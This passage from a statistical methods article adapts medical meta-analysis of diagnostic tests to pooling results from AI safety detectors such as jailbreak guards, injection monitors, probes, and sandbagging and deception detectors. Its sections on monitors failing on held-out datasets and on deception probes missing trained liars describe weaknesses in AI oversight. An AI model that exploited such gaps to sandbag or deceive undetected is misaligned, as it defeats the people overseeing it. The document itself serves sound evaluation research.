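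Fitting the model to both category boundaries in the breast cancer data gave a slope of 0.22, closer to the regression of sensitivity on FPR (0.11) than to the Rutter-Gatsonis slope (0.49). The model also made it possible to test whether a study's FPR depended on the height of its curve, and there was no sign that it did (p = 0.32). When doctors counted only "malignant" as positive, the median sensitivity was 69% at an FPR of about 0.1%. The curves fitted to a single threshold predict sensitivities of 80%, 42% and almost zero at that FPR. This is a severe test, because that FPR is far outside the range of most of the single-threshold results, but reviewers of strict detectors will often be tempted to extrapolate in the same way.

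Other models use the threshold values themselves. Steinhauser and colleagues (2016) assume that scores in each class follow a normal or logistic distribution, if necessary after taking logarithms. The transformed error rates are then linear functions of the threshold, and the lines can differ between studies in intercept, slope or both. Shim fitted this model to all 34 cutoffs in the 13 prostate cancer studies. The AUROC was 0.749, compared with 0.794 when the bivariate model used only each study's best cutoff. Avoiding favourable selection by using all the cutoffs would lower the AUROC, though the two models also differ in other ways. Shim notes that the method needs a correction when a count is zero.

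The model of Jones and colleagues (2019) is more flexible. It assumes that scores follow a logistic distribution after a Box-Cox transformation (a power transformation or the logarithm), and it estimates the transformation from the data. The centre and spread of the scores in both classes can vary between studies. The model uses the exact counts between neighbouring thresholds, so it can handle counts of zero. Derezea and colleagues recommend a model of this type for tests with explicit numerical thresholds. Such a model can estimate error rates at thresholds that no study reported, and it may give more precise estimates even if only one threshold matters.

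Hoyer and Kuss adapt survival analysis, with the score in place of time. A case "survives" until the threshold passes its score, and a published cutoff shows only whether the score lies above or below it. They choose among several distributions, such as the Weibull and the log-logistic, by how well each fits.

### The depression scale comparison

Negeri and colleagues tested these three models on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 30. They had the individual scores of 4,475 women in 22 studies, 758 of whom had major depression, so they knew the results at every cutoff. They then hid the results that the original papers had not published. Eighteen of the papers reported results at a cutoff of 13 points, but only six did at 15.

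The reference was the bivariate model, fitted to the complete data separately at each cutoff. The table shows how far each method's estimates were from the reference, on average across cutoffs of 7 to 15 points, when the method used only the published results.

| Method | Difference in sensitivity | Difference in specificity | AUROC, published results | AUROC, complete data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
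| Bivariate, one cutoff at a time | 5 points | 6 points | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Steinhauser and colleagues | 2 points | 1 point | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Jones and colleagues | 1 point | 1 point | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Hoyer and Kuss | 2 points | 2 points | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The ordinary method was off by as much as 9 points for sensitivity and 14 for specificity, although its AUROC did not change. It underestimated sensitivity at most cutoffs and overestimated specificity, probably because researchers publish results for low cutoffs mainly when their participants score low. In such a group, fewer women score above a cutoff of 7, whether or not they are depressed. Teams that test AI detectors could create the same bias by publishing results only for the thresholds that suit their score distributions.

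The multiple-threshold models removed most of this bias, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. The range was just as wide with the complete data, so the missing cutoffs did not cause it. The researchers attribute the differences to the distributions the models assume. So pooled error rates at well-covered thresholds seem fairly reliable, but the area under the whole curve depends heavily on which model is used.

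This comparison uses a reasonable benchmark rather than known true values. An earlier comparison on another depression questionnaire, with 45 studies and 15,020 participants, gave similar results for the models of Steinhauser and Jones.

### Scores without a common unit

A detector score of 0.7 has no shared meaning across studies, whereas a score of 13 on the Edinburgh scale always comes from the same questions and a blood level of 100 ng/L is the same concentration in every hospital. A probe's score depends on the layer, the monitored model and the mix of training examples. A guard model might give 0.7 as the relative probability of one word, while a language model monitor might give 70 because its prompt asked for a number up to 100.

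If one probe's scores are the squares of another's, their ROC curves are the same, but a threshold of 0.7 on the first matches 0.84 on the second. Pooling their results at 0.7 would combine different operating points. The models of Steinhauser, Jones, and Hoyer and Kuss would treat the gap between those points as a real difference between the evaluations.

Analysts can pool raw thresholds if every team ran exactly the same detector. Guard models must have the same weights and prompt format, and probes must also monitor the same model. Detectors such as MTK need the same reference prompts as well. Scores may still drift between datasets, but the random effects in the pooling models are meant to absorb this variation.

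Some detectors have output categories that suit the model of Hamza and colleagues. Qwen3Guard's "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" labels resemble the three results of the needle samples. An evaluation that reports results in both strict and loose mode gives two points on the curve, and everyone who uses the same version has the same category boundaries.

### Pooling at a local false positive rate

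When evaluations use different detectors, reviewers can match thresholds by the share of benign cases flagged instead of by score. Each team sets a threshold that flags, say, 5% of its own benign cases, and reviewers pool only the sensitivities. Repeating this at 1%, 2% and 10% gives several points on a summary curve without assuming any distribution for the scores. The same evaluations should supply all the points. Otherwise the curve could bend just because teams with weak detectors left out their results at 1%.

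The result depends on how close each team's true FPR is to its target. With 200 calibration cases and a 5% target, the true FPR is expected to fall between 2.8% and 9.0%. On the curve for the six invented evaluations, that range corresponds to sensitivities from 37% to 67%, so the detector would seem to vary a lot between evaluations even though only the calibration differed. Reviewers should check the FPR on separate benign cases and exclude or adjust results whose FPR is far from the target.

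Having every case's score and label would be better still. For each unsafe case, the reviewer can calculate the percentage of benign cases in the same evaluation that score at least as high. An unsafe case that outscores 97% of benign cases gets a value of 3%, whatever units the detector uses. The share of unsafe cases with values of 5% or less is the sensitivity at an FPR of 5%, and repeating the calculation at other values traces the whole ROC curve.

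| What reviewers pool | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Results at raw thresholds | Every team ran the same detector | Scores can drift between datasets |
| Sensitivity at a fixed local FPR | Teams calibrated on enough benign cases | Gives only the FPRs that papers report |
| Scores and labels for every case | Teams share their data | Takes more work to collect and check |

Medical researchers struggle to obtain such data. For the Edinburgh scale, researchers contributed data from 56 of 81 eligible samples, and Negeri and colleagues describe the collection as expensive and slow. Detector scores should be easier to share, because a file with a score, a label and a scenario number for each case contains no private conversations or attack prompts. However, neither approach corrects for differences in how difficult the benign cases are. An FPR of 5% is easier to achieve on simple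 instructions than on alarming but harmless requests.

### A curve with a step in it

All the models above produce smooth curves, but MTK's curve for SAA attacks on Llama-2 has a step, where sensitivity rises from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues measured these FPRs on 500 benign prompts, so the two ends of the step differ by 11 false positives.

A symmetric curve (β = 0) with the same AUROC, 0.942, would give a sensitivity of about 76% at the lower FPR, which is far too high, and 82% at the higher one, which is too low. To fit the jump, a straight line on the logit scale would need a slope of about 20 or more, meaning that the attack scores are packed at least 20 times as tightly as the benign ones. The slopes in Hamza and colleagues' two examples were 0.22 and 0.80. A model that forces all evaluations to share one slope could not fit both this attack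 family and ordinary ones.

The 850 SAA prompts with different requests show nearly the same pattern, so it probably isn't caused by the other 500 all sharing one request. The AUROC for the 850 prompts was 0.940, so the area above the ROC curve is 0.060. Sensitivity was 11.2% at an FPR of 5.4%, so at least 0.048 of that area lies at FPRs below 5.4%. That leaves at most 0.012 at higher FPRs, so MTK must catch at least half of the attacks by the time its FPR reaches about 8%, provided the AUROC and the FPR come from the same benign prompts.

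Pooling at a fixed FPR does not solve the problem. If one team's threshold were just above the cluster of attack scores and another's just below, they would report sensitivities of 11% and 100%. The average would be 56%, or about 92% if taken on the logit scale after the usual correction for a zero count, and neither figure would match what either team observed. Reviewers who have the scores can plot each attack family's curve before fitting anything. If a family's curve has a step, they should leave that family out of the smooth curve and report its sensitivity at several closely spaced FPRs.

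## Measuring and explaining differences between evaluations

Two pools of evaluations can have the same average for different reasons. In the earlier example, six teams tested one monitor at different thresholds, and the curve they share gives a sensitivity of 51% at an FPR of 5%. Suppose six other teams each test a detector on 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 benign runs, all with an FPR of exactly 5%. Three measure a sensitivity of 12.5% and three measure 88.7%. The average is again 51%, whether the reviewer averages the rates or their logits.

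The 51% figure is correct for every team in the threshold example, since each would get it by setting its threshold to give an FPR of 5%, but it is wrong for every team in the two-group example. A reviewer therefore has to find out how much the evaluations differ and whether they lie at different points on one curve or on different curves.

### How much the evaluations differ

The basic measures are the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ of the true logit sensitivities and specificities. Besides converting them into ranges, a reviewer can convert them into median odds ratios. Take two evaluations at random and divide the higher odds of catching an unsafe case by the lower odds. The median of this ratio over all such pairs is

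median odds ratio = exp(0.954σ).

When σ = 1, the median odds ratio is 2.6. Two typical evaluations in such a pool differ about as much as sensitivities of 60% and 80%, because a sensitivity of 60% has odds of 1.5, and multiplying those by 2.6 gives odds of 3.9, or a sensitivity of about 80%. The median odds ratio is about 5 in the threshold example and 8 in the two-group example. In 60 Cochrane reviews of medical tests, *New measures improved the reporting of heterogeneity* found median odds ratios from 1.13 to 10.7 for sensitivity and 1.18 to 19.7 for specificity.

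The same paper recommends reporting the area of the 95% prediction region, which ranged from 5% to 97% in those reviews. The area reflects variation in both sensitivity and specificity, but it can be small even when evaluations differ in ways that matter for detectors. In the threshold example, the region is a line with no area, although sensitivity ranges from 12% to 92%. The area can also be small when all the specificities are close to 100%, even if one evaluation has ten times as many false alarms as another. Reviewers should therefore plot the region as well as report its area.

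### Along one curve or between curves

The correlation ρ between logit sensitivity and logit specificity helps to separate the two kinds of variation. Under the bivariate model, the variance of logit sensitivity among evaluations with the same specificity is

σ₁²(1 − ρ²).

Naaktgeboren, Ochodo and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing variability in results in systematic reviews of diagnostic studies*, recommend the bivariate model partly because it provides this conditional variance. In the threshold example, ρ is −1, so the conditional variance is zero. In the two-group example, specificity is constant and cannot explain any of the variance, so the conditional variance equals the full variance, 4.8.

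Real pools fall in between. For the 45 studies of dentists reading X-rays, ρ was −0.52, so movement along a shared curve leaves 73% of the variance in logit sensitivity unexplained. The 95% interval for ρ corresponds to an unexplained share of 44% to 96%.

An experiment by Fomin shows both kinds of variation in a language model monitor. Llama-3.1-8B judged the same 10,054 prompts under four sets of instructions. The malicious prompts were indirect injections, commands an attacker has hidden in an email, a table or a tool's output.

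| Instructions to the monitor | Sensitivity | FPR | Logit sensitivity minus logit FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request to classify | 11.0% | 1.4% | 2.2 |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 4.1 |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 3.2 |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 4.0 |

The last column would be constant if the instructions had changed only how readily the model flagged a prompt and the model's ROC curve were symmetric. Naming the attack doubled sensitivity and reduced false alarms, which put the monitor on a better curve. Switching from that version to the security analyst role raised both sensitivity and false alarms but barely changed the last column, which looks like a lower threshold on the same curve. Across the four versions, the correlation between logit sensitivity and logit specificity is −0.90, but with only four points, unrelated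 rates would correlate that strongly about one time in ten.

### Why I-squared misleads

Many medical reviews summarize heterogeneity with I-squared, the share of the variation between results that is not due to chance. For one rate it is approximately

I² = σ² / (σ² + s²),

where s² is the typical sampling variance. Because s² shrinks as evaluations get larger, I² depends on their size as well as on how much they differ. With a median sensitivity of 60%, it would be:

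| True sensitivity in 95% of evaluations | Unsafe cases per evaluation | I² |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 69% | 20 | 16% |
| 50% to 69% | 1,000 | 91% |
| 17% to 91% | 20 | 83% |
| 17% to 91% | 1,000 | 99.6% |

A pool of large evaluations with modest differences can have a higher I² than a pool of small evaluations with much larger differences. Tests of jailbreak detectors often use thousands of prompts, so the I² of a pool of these tests will nearly always be close to 100%.

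I² is also calculated separately for sensitivity and specificity, so it counts differences in threshold as heterogeneity. It exceeds 99% for sensitivity in both invented examples, even though the threshold example uses a single monitor whose curve never changed. A bivariate version exists, but it depends on sample size too, as Plana, Arevalo-Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) note in *Meta-DiSc 2.0*, which describes free software for pooling studies of medical tests.

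Reviewers still use I². Of the 53 meta-analyses that Naaktgeboren and colleagues examined, 31 reported it, while only 7 gave a between-study variance and 3 a prediction interval or region. A later survey, *Heterogeneity in Systematic Reviews of Medical Imaging Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies*, found I² in 185 of 242 reviews. In 122 of those, the reviewers had fitted the bivariate model, so they already had better measures of heterogeneity available.

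### Explaining the two groups with a covariate

Suppose the three teams with high sensitivity tested their detectors on data from the same source as the training data, and the other three used new sources. Meta-regression adds this fact to the model as a covariate x, which is 1 for a shared source and 0 for a new one:

logit(sensitivityᵢ) = μ₁ + γ₁xᵢ + uᵢ

logit(specificityᵢ) = μ₂ + γ₂xᵢ + vᵢ

The terms u and v are the differences that remain between evaluations, and they follow a bivariate normal distribution as before. In the two-group example, μ₁ is −1.95 and γ₁ is 4.01, which give a sensitivity of 12.5% for new sources and 88.7% for shared ones. The remaining variance falls from 4.8 to zero. γ₂ is zero because the FPR is the same in every evaluation.

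Without the covariate, the prediction interval formula gives a range of 0.1% to 99.9% for the next evaluation's sensitivity. If the pattern holds, a reviewer who knows where the next dataset comes from could use the covariate to make a useful prediction.

Plana and colleagues apply the method to 19 studies that screened newborns for serious heart defects by measuring the oxygen in their blood. Specificity was 99.6% in studies that tested within 24 hours of birth and 99.9% in studies that tested later, so the false alarm rate was several times higher in the early tests. Sensitivity was 79.5% in the early tests and 73.6% in the later ones, with widely overlapping intervals. Timing therefore explained some of the variation in false alarms but did not clearly explain any of the variation in missed cases.

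Their software assumes that the remaining variances are equal in both groups, and they advise checking this. The assumption may often fail for detectors, because results on familiar data tend to cluster near the top of the scale, while results on new data can fall almost anywhere. A shared variance would then be too large for the familiar data and too small for the new data.

### Why six evaluations support few explanations

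With six evaluations, many irrelevant features could separate the three high results from the three low ones just as well. Six evaluations can be divided into two sets of three in only ten ways, so a feature that three of them share by chance has a one in ten probability of matching the split between high and low results. If a reviewer records ten such features and they are independent, the probability that at least one matches is 65%. With twelve evaluations in two groups of six, that probability is only about 2%.

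Including several covariates at once makes overfitting more likely. Each covariate adds two coefficients to a model that already has five parameters, and six evaluations provide only twelve rates. Five covariates and an intercept can usually fit any six sensitivities exactly. The model then has no remaining variation to estimate, and the exact fit is no evidence that the covariates explain the differences.

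Meta-regression cannot separate the effects of features that occur together, even with more evaluations. If the teams that used familiar data also monitored larger models, for example, reviewers cannot determine which feature mattered. They can reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion by choosing one or two covariates before they see the results and treating any other pattern as a hypothesis.

AI researchers can then test the hypothesis directly by changing one feature of the evaluation and rerunning it with the same detector and threshold. Such experiments provide the clearest evidence on why detector results differ.

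### Easy and hard benign cases

Abbasi and colleagues combined tool counts and behavioural features in a logistic regression and applied it at a single threshold to different kinds of agent runs without a successful attack. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs, 38.7% of hard negatives and 21.8% of runs in which an attack had failed. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to count runs with failed attacks as benign.

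Two teams could therefore test this detector at the same threshold and report very different false positive rates. A team that used only ordinary benign runs would find 11.8%, and a team whose benign runs were half hard negatives would find 25%. Both would measure the same sensitivity, so the detector would seem to have two different ROC curves. The mix also affects precision. With attacks making up 2% of sessions, 11.7% of flags would be correct if all benign runs were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

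Fomin's results show a similar spread between sources of benign text. At a threshold of 0.5, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the emails in the Enron collection. Three other sources had rates between 2.0% and 7.6%. The standard deviation of the logits of these five rates is about 1.5, and the median odds ratio is about 4.

The share of hard negatives is an obvious covariate, but teams define "hard" differently. Reporting the FPR for each kind of benign case is more useful, because readers can then weight the rates by how common each kind is in their own setting. For a service where 5% of benign runs resemble the hard negatives, the rates Abbasi and colleagues found would give an FPR of 0.95 × 11.8% + 0.05 × 38.7%, or about 13%.

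### Datasets that differ within one type of attack

A reviewer might expect the type of attack to explain much of the variation in sensitivity. Fomin's tests with whole datasets held out suggest that it would not. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts:

| Dataset | Type of attack | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Indirect injection | 98.9% |
| LLMail | Indirect injection | 71.4% |
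| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 79.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 55.8% |

AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but sensitivity differs by 48 points between them. Fomin found more variation within types of attack than between them.

Pooling these six results would give a summary sensitivity of 82% and a standard deviation of about 1.7 on the logit scale. The standard deviation is as large as in the threshold example, even though the threshold here was always 0.5. The 95% prediction interval for sensitivity on another dataset would run from 2.5% to 99.9%.

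The monitored model also affects results, but inconsistently. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Across four models, holding out datasets lowered the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Separate covariates for dataset and model would miss effects specific to a combination of the two, and a term for every combination would need far more evaluations than anyone is likely to have.

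Ranking also differs across the six datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, and their best thresholds from 0.01 to 0.73. Some of the spread in thresholds comes from class balance, because Fomin compared thresholds by F1. Two datasets, BIPIA and Deepset, had a best threshold of 0.01. In BIPIA, 95% of prompts are malicious, so flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.98, which favours a very low threshold regardless of the scores. Deepset is a better comparison with Jayavibhav, whose best threshold was 0.73, because 37% of Deepset's prompts and about half of Jayavibhav's are malicious. The difference between their thresholds therefore probably reflects a real shift in scores.

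The dataset clearly affects the results, but which of its properties is responsible remains unclear. The probe recognizes datasets, but this may not explain the gap. Fomin found 14 features among the 50 with the largest weights in a related classifier whose value depended on particular datasets. Removing them changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they caused the gap. Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalize changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

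### When a detector learns which model wrote the text

Results sometimes differ because an evaluation is flawed. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. Probes that read embeddings of the text caught 89% of the sandbagging cases (95% interval 82% to 94%) in a test that mixed text from different models. The probes caught 2% (0% to 8%) when the sandbagging and honest text came from the same model.

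The probes had learned to recognize which model wrote a text. They could even separate one model's honest text from another's. Another method, which checks a model's consistency across contexts, caught 67% of cases of deception at a 5% false positive rate, so the task was possible.

The 89% and the 2% estimate different quantities, so a meta-regression shouldn't be used to explain the gap between them, even though a covariate for same-model controls would separate them. The 89% measures how well the probes identify which model wrote the text. A reviewer interested in sandbagging should exclude it, and should treat any evaluation whose unsafe and benign cases come from different models as suspect until someone has run the honest-against-honest comparison.

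Lin and colleagues found a related problem with using a trusted language model as a monitor. The monitor's suspicion had a strong negative correlation with the correctness of an answer (−0.66). Such a monitor could perform well on a dataset where the deceptive answers are wrong and the honest ones right, but much worse where honest models also make mistakes.

### How researchers produce the lies

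Evaluations of deception detectors also differ in how researchers get a model to lie. Cooney and colleagues compared models they had instructed to lie with models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The table gives medians for three detectors. The follow-up probe reads the model's activations while the model answers "did you lie?", and the classifier uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions.

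| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Trained | AUROC, instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe from 2025 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The deception probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 because of both poorer ranking and the choice of threshold. If its scores for the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. Poorer ranking would then explain roughly half of the fall, and the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1% of ordinary completions, would explain the rest.

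The trained models also told a different kind of lie, so the comparison changed two things at once. The researchers therefore also tested ordinary models instructed to hide the belief about gender. The deception probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still close to chance, which suggests that the kind of lie was the problem. The follow-up probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training probably caused its decline on the trained models. This one extra experiment largely separated the two explanations, which a meta-regression of published results could hardly have done.

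A language model that read the models' private reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. But Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favours a detector that reads reasoning.

The decline is not always so steep. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their own answers were to be true and treated a low probability as a sign of deception. The best AUROC was 0.99 when models were instructed to deceive and 0.89 when they deceived without such instructions. Reviewers who pool deception results should record how each team produced the lies and give this covariate priority over most others.

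### Are the evaluations draws from one population?

The pooling models assume that evaluations are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the reviewer has no reason to expect any particular evaluation to give a higher result than another. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues point out in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, their guidance for Cochrane reviewers, that the models also have to assume a distribution for the population the evaluations come from, usually a normal one.

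The two-group example violates both assumptions once the reviewer knows where the data came from. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put about 30% of evaluations between sensitivities of 30% and 70%, but none of the six falls in that range. Adding the covariate helps because evaluations then need to be exchangeable only within each group.

A deeper objection is that nobody samples benchmarks from a population. Researchers build them from public datasets, known attacks and models they can run cheaply, and other teams reuse them because they are available. A hospital study at least samples patients who came for treatment. No list of possible jailbreak benchmarks exists to sample from, so it is unclear what the population mean would refer to.

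Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, face the same difficulty with leaderboards that rank AI agents. They treat benchmarks as a sample of contemporary agent evaluations and limit their conclusions accordingly. They caution that generalizing to new tasks like those in a benchmark does not show that the benchmark represents all real uses.

Even with that limit, their model supports spreading a fixed number of tasks over several benchmarks. Using nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. More tasks from one benchmark cannot average out that benchmark's peculiarities. The same applies to detectors. In the pool of Fomin's six malicious datasets, the 95% confidence interval for average sensitivity would be about 53% to 95% even if every dataset had unlimited prompts.

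Defenders of pooling can also reply that the model fairly describes the existing evaluations, whatever population they came from. It estimates each evaluation's sensitivity by partial pooling, which moves the measured result towards the average by an amount that depends on the data. On the logit scale, the measured result gets a weight of σ²/(σ² + s²) and the average gets the rest.

Suppose one team's detector catches 19 of 20 unsafe runs, in a pool with an average sensitivity of 60%. If σ is 0.2, meaning the other evaluations closely agree, partial pooling lowers this team's estimate from 95% to about 62%. If σ is 1.74, as in the threshold example, the estimate falls only to about 91%. In the two-group example, with 1,000 unsafe runs per team, the estimates stay within 0.1 percentage points of 12.5% and 88.7%. Readers can therefore still see the two groups after partial pooling, as long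 as the reviewer publishes the six estimates and the variance along with the average.

This reply convincingly justifies pooling as a description. It does not justify a prediction region for deployment, because results may vary more or less across convenient benchmarks than across real uses. Fomin makes a similar point about testing on held-out datasets. If the datasets were built the same way, the test understates how much performance will fall in deployment, and if they are unrepresentative, it can err in either direction.

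Reviewers can partly check the prediction region by leaving out one evaluation, refitting the model and seeing whether the missing result falls inside the region. Leaving out all the evaluations from one team or one source of prompts is a harder test, and closer to what a developer with a new application faces. Reviewers still need to be cautious about a pass when the region is very wide, because an interval like the one from 0.1% to 99.9% in the two-group example would contain almost any result.

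## When a pooled figure should not guide a decision

Even if a reviewer collects results carefully and fits a suitable model, the pooled figure can mislead a developer for several reasons that adding more papers of the same kind would not fix. The published results may be unrepresentative, or the deployment may differ from every evaluation in the pool. Unsafe cases may be so rare in deployment that most flags are false. The average may also hide an attack that the detector almost never catches.

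### Papers that report only their best cutoffs

Choosing a cutoff after seeing the results makes a detector look better than it is, and pooling many such evaluations makes the inflated figure look more certain. Suppose a detector's true average sensitivity is 80%, but teams publish only favourable cutoffs, so the published sensitivities average 85%. If they have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval from four papers will run from about 75% to 95%, which includes the true value. With a hundred papers, it will run from about 83% to 87% and exclude the true value.

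Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2017), in *Selective Cutoff Reporting in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, measured this bias for the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. They obtained individual scores from 13 of 16 published studies, covering 4,589 patients, 1,037 of whom had major depression. At each cutoff they fitted the bivariate model twice, once to the studies that had published results for that cutoff and once to all 13.

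| Cutoff | Studies that published it | Sensitivity, published results | Sensitivity, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 85% | 97% |
| 8 | 4 | 79% | 93% |
| 9 | 4 | 78% | 89% |
| 10 (standard) | 11 | 85% | 87% |
| 11 | 5 | 92% | 83% |
| 12 | 6 | 82% | 77% |
| 13 | 4 | 82% | 67% |
| 14 | 3 | 71% | 59% |
| 15 | 4 | 61% | 52% |

Specificity differed by no more than one point at any cutoff. Published sensitivity, however, rises from 78% at a cutoff of 9 to 92% at 11, which is impossible in a fixed group of patients because a higher cutoff can only remove flags. The rise occurred because different studies supplied the results at different cutoffs. Researchers tended to publish results for lower cutoffs when the questionnaire missed many cases at the standard cutoff, and for higher ones when it caught nearly all of them. The pooled sensitivity was therefore too low at cutoffs below 10 and too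 high at those above it.

The problem did not show in the confidence intervals. At a cutoff of 13, the interval for sensitivity was 75% to 87% in the published results, based on 186 people with depression, and 56% to 77% in the full data, based on 1,037. The smaller dataset produced the narrower interval, probably because the four studies that published this cutoff had similar sensitivities, so the model estimated little variation between them.

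Only three of the nine differences in sensitivity have 95% intervals that exclude zero. But the differences at cutoffs above 10 all go in one direction and those at cutoffs below 10 all go in the other, which fits the publishing pattern. The size of the bias may not be the same for AI detectors.

Studies can also agree because each one's cutoff was tuned to its own data. At a cutoff of 10, the variance of logit sensitivity across the 13 studies was 1.95. When Levis and colleagues instead used each study's own best cutoff, the variance fell to 0.68, and the summary point was 92% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Those cutoffs ranged from 5 to 15, so no clinic could put the summary point into practice.

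For AI detectors, the equivalent sign would be a pooled sensitivity that is higher at an FPR of 1% than at 5%. The reviewer can then keep only the evaluations that report sensitivity at both rates, or ask the teams for the score and label of every case. If the teams won't share scores, a multiple-threshold model may help. Levis and colleagues warn against models that assume cutoffs are missing at random, but in the comparison by Negeri and colleagues, models fitted to published cutoffs removed most of the bias.

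Substituting results at another cutoff when a study has not published results at the standard one makes the problem worse. *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2), Patient Health Questionnaire-8* (Thombs, Benedetti and colleagues, 2014) describes reviews that did this. Studies probably omit the standard cutoff most often when it performed poorly, so the substitutes tend to be too favourable. Excluding studies that omit the standard cutoff is safer but can discard much of the evidence. One review of another depression scale lost 16 of 41 otherwise eligible studies this way.

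Reviewers also can't rely entirely on a paper's statement that the cutoff was fixed in advance. Levis and colleagues cite a review of a blood test for clots in which researchers described 76 cutoffs as prespecified. These ranged from 40 to 1,000 ng/mL, so some were probably not set before the study. A registered plan or a public calibration set is better evidence.

### Evaluations that nobody published

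Entire evaluations can be missing too. A team whose detector performs badly may not publish the result, and developers don't have to register their tests, so reviewers can't count the missing ones. Medicine offers little guidance on how common this is. *Investigation of publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (van Enst, Ochodo and colleagues, 2014) describes one comparison of registered diagnostic studies with their publications, which found selective publication but was too small for firm conclusions. Another project followed conference abstracts and found no evidence of bias after acceptance.

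The usual statistical check looks for small evaluations that report better results than large ones, on the theory that researchers more readily abandon a small study with a poor result. Deeks' test measures performance by the log diagnostic odds ratio, which is logit sensitivity minus logit FPR. It fits a weighted regression line of this measure against 1/√ESS, where ESS is the effective sample size:

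ESS = 4 · unsafe cases · benign cases / (unsafe cases + benign cases).

An evaluation with 50 unsafe and 5,000 benign cases has an effective size of only 198, because the few unsafe cases limit how precisely it can measure performance. If the line slopes significantly upward, the smaller evaluations have better reported results.

The older Begg and Egger tests use the standard error of the log diagnostic odds ratio instead. That standard error changes with the threshold, so these tests often raise false alarms. When van Enst and colleagues applied all three tests to 92 meta-analyses, up to 34% of the results disagreed.

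Deeks' test has low power when the diagnostic odds ratio varies between evaluations, as it usually will for AI detectors. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that no evaluations are missing. A significant result is also hard to interpret. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* (2026), the test was significant for 12 studies (p = 0.022), mainly because of two small ones with extreme results. In one of them, six patients had the condition and the AI classified everyone correctly. The reviewers declined to call this publication bias, because real differences in accuracy and threshold can produce the same result.

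The result of Deeks' test can also depend on which studies the reviewer includes. In *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder* (2026), the test gave p = 0.50 for 26 studies and p < 0.001 for 21 studies with independent datasets. Among 16 studies with clearly defined reference standards, the slope had the opposite sign.

A selection model asks a more useful question, which is how far the pooled result would move if a given share of evaluations were missing. Zhou, Huang and Hattori (2021), in *A likelihood-based sensitivity analysis for publication bias on the summary ROC*, assume that the probability of publication depends on how statistically impressive a result is:

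P(published) = Φ(α + β · t),

where t could be the log diagnostic odds ratio divided by its standard error. The reviewer assumes that some overall share of evaluations reached publication, and the software re-estimates the summary curve to fit that assumption. Repeating this for shares of, say, 100%, 80% and 60% shows how much the conclusion depends on it. The reviewer can also base t on sensitivity or specificity alone. Selection on sensitivity seems plausible for detectors that teams advertise by their catch rate at a fixed FPR.

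In an example from *A likelihood-based sensitivity analysis for addressing publication bias in meta-analysis* (2024), the area under the summary curve was 0.925 assuming every study had been published, and the conclusion about accuracy held under the selection mechanisms tested. Such a result is reassuring only under those mechanisms, because researchers can't determine the true share of missing studies from the published data. A selection model also does not correct sensitivities inflated by tuning.

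Simple arithmetic can show whether missing results could change a decision. If 20 published evaluations have an average sensitivity of 80% and ten unpublished ones average 50%, the overall average is 70%. A developer who needs at least 75% should not rely on the published average without ruling out unpublished results this low. If a detector is public, evaluators can avoid the problem by rerunning it on every suitable public dataset and publishing all the results, though any selection in the datasets themselves would remain.

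### Rare unsafe cases

Sensitivity and FPR can both be accurate while most of a detector's flags are false, because precision depends on the prevalence π:

precision = π · sensitivity / (π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · FPR).

Abbasi and colleagues illustrate this with their logistic regression on tool counts and behavioural features. It had an AUROC of 0.879, and its threshold gave a sensitivity of 77.1% and an FPR of 19.2%. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, 1,000 sessions include 20 hijacked ones and 980 others. The detector flags about 15 of the hijacked sessions and 188 of the others, so its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one.

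| Prevalence | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 31% | 2.2 |
| 2% | 7.6% | 12 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 249 |

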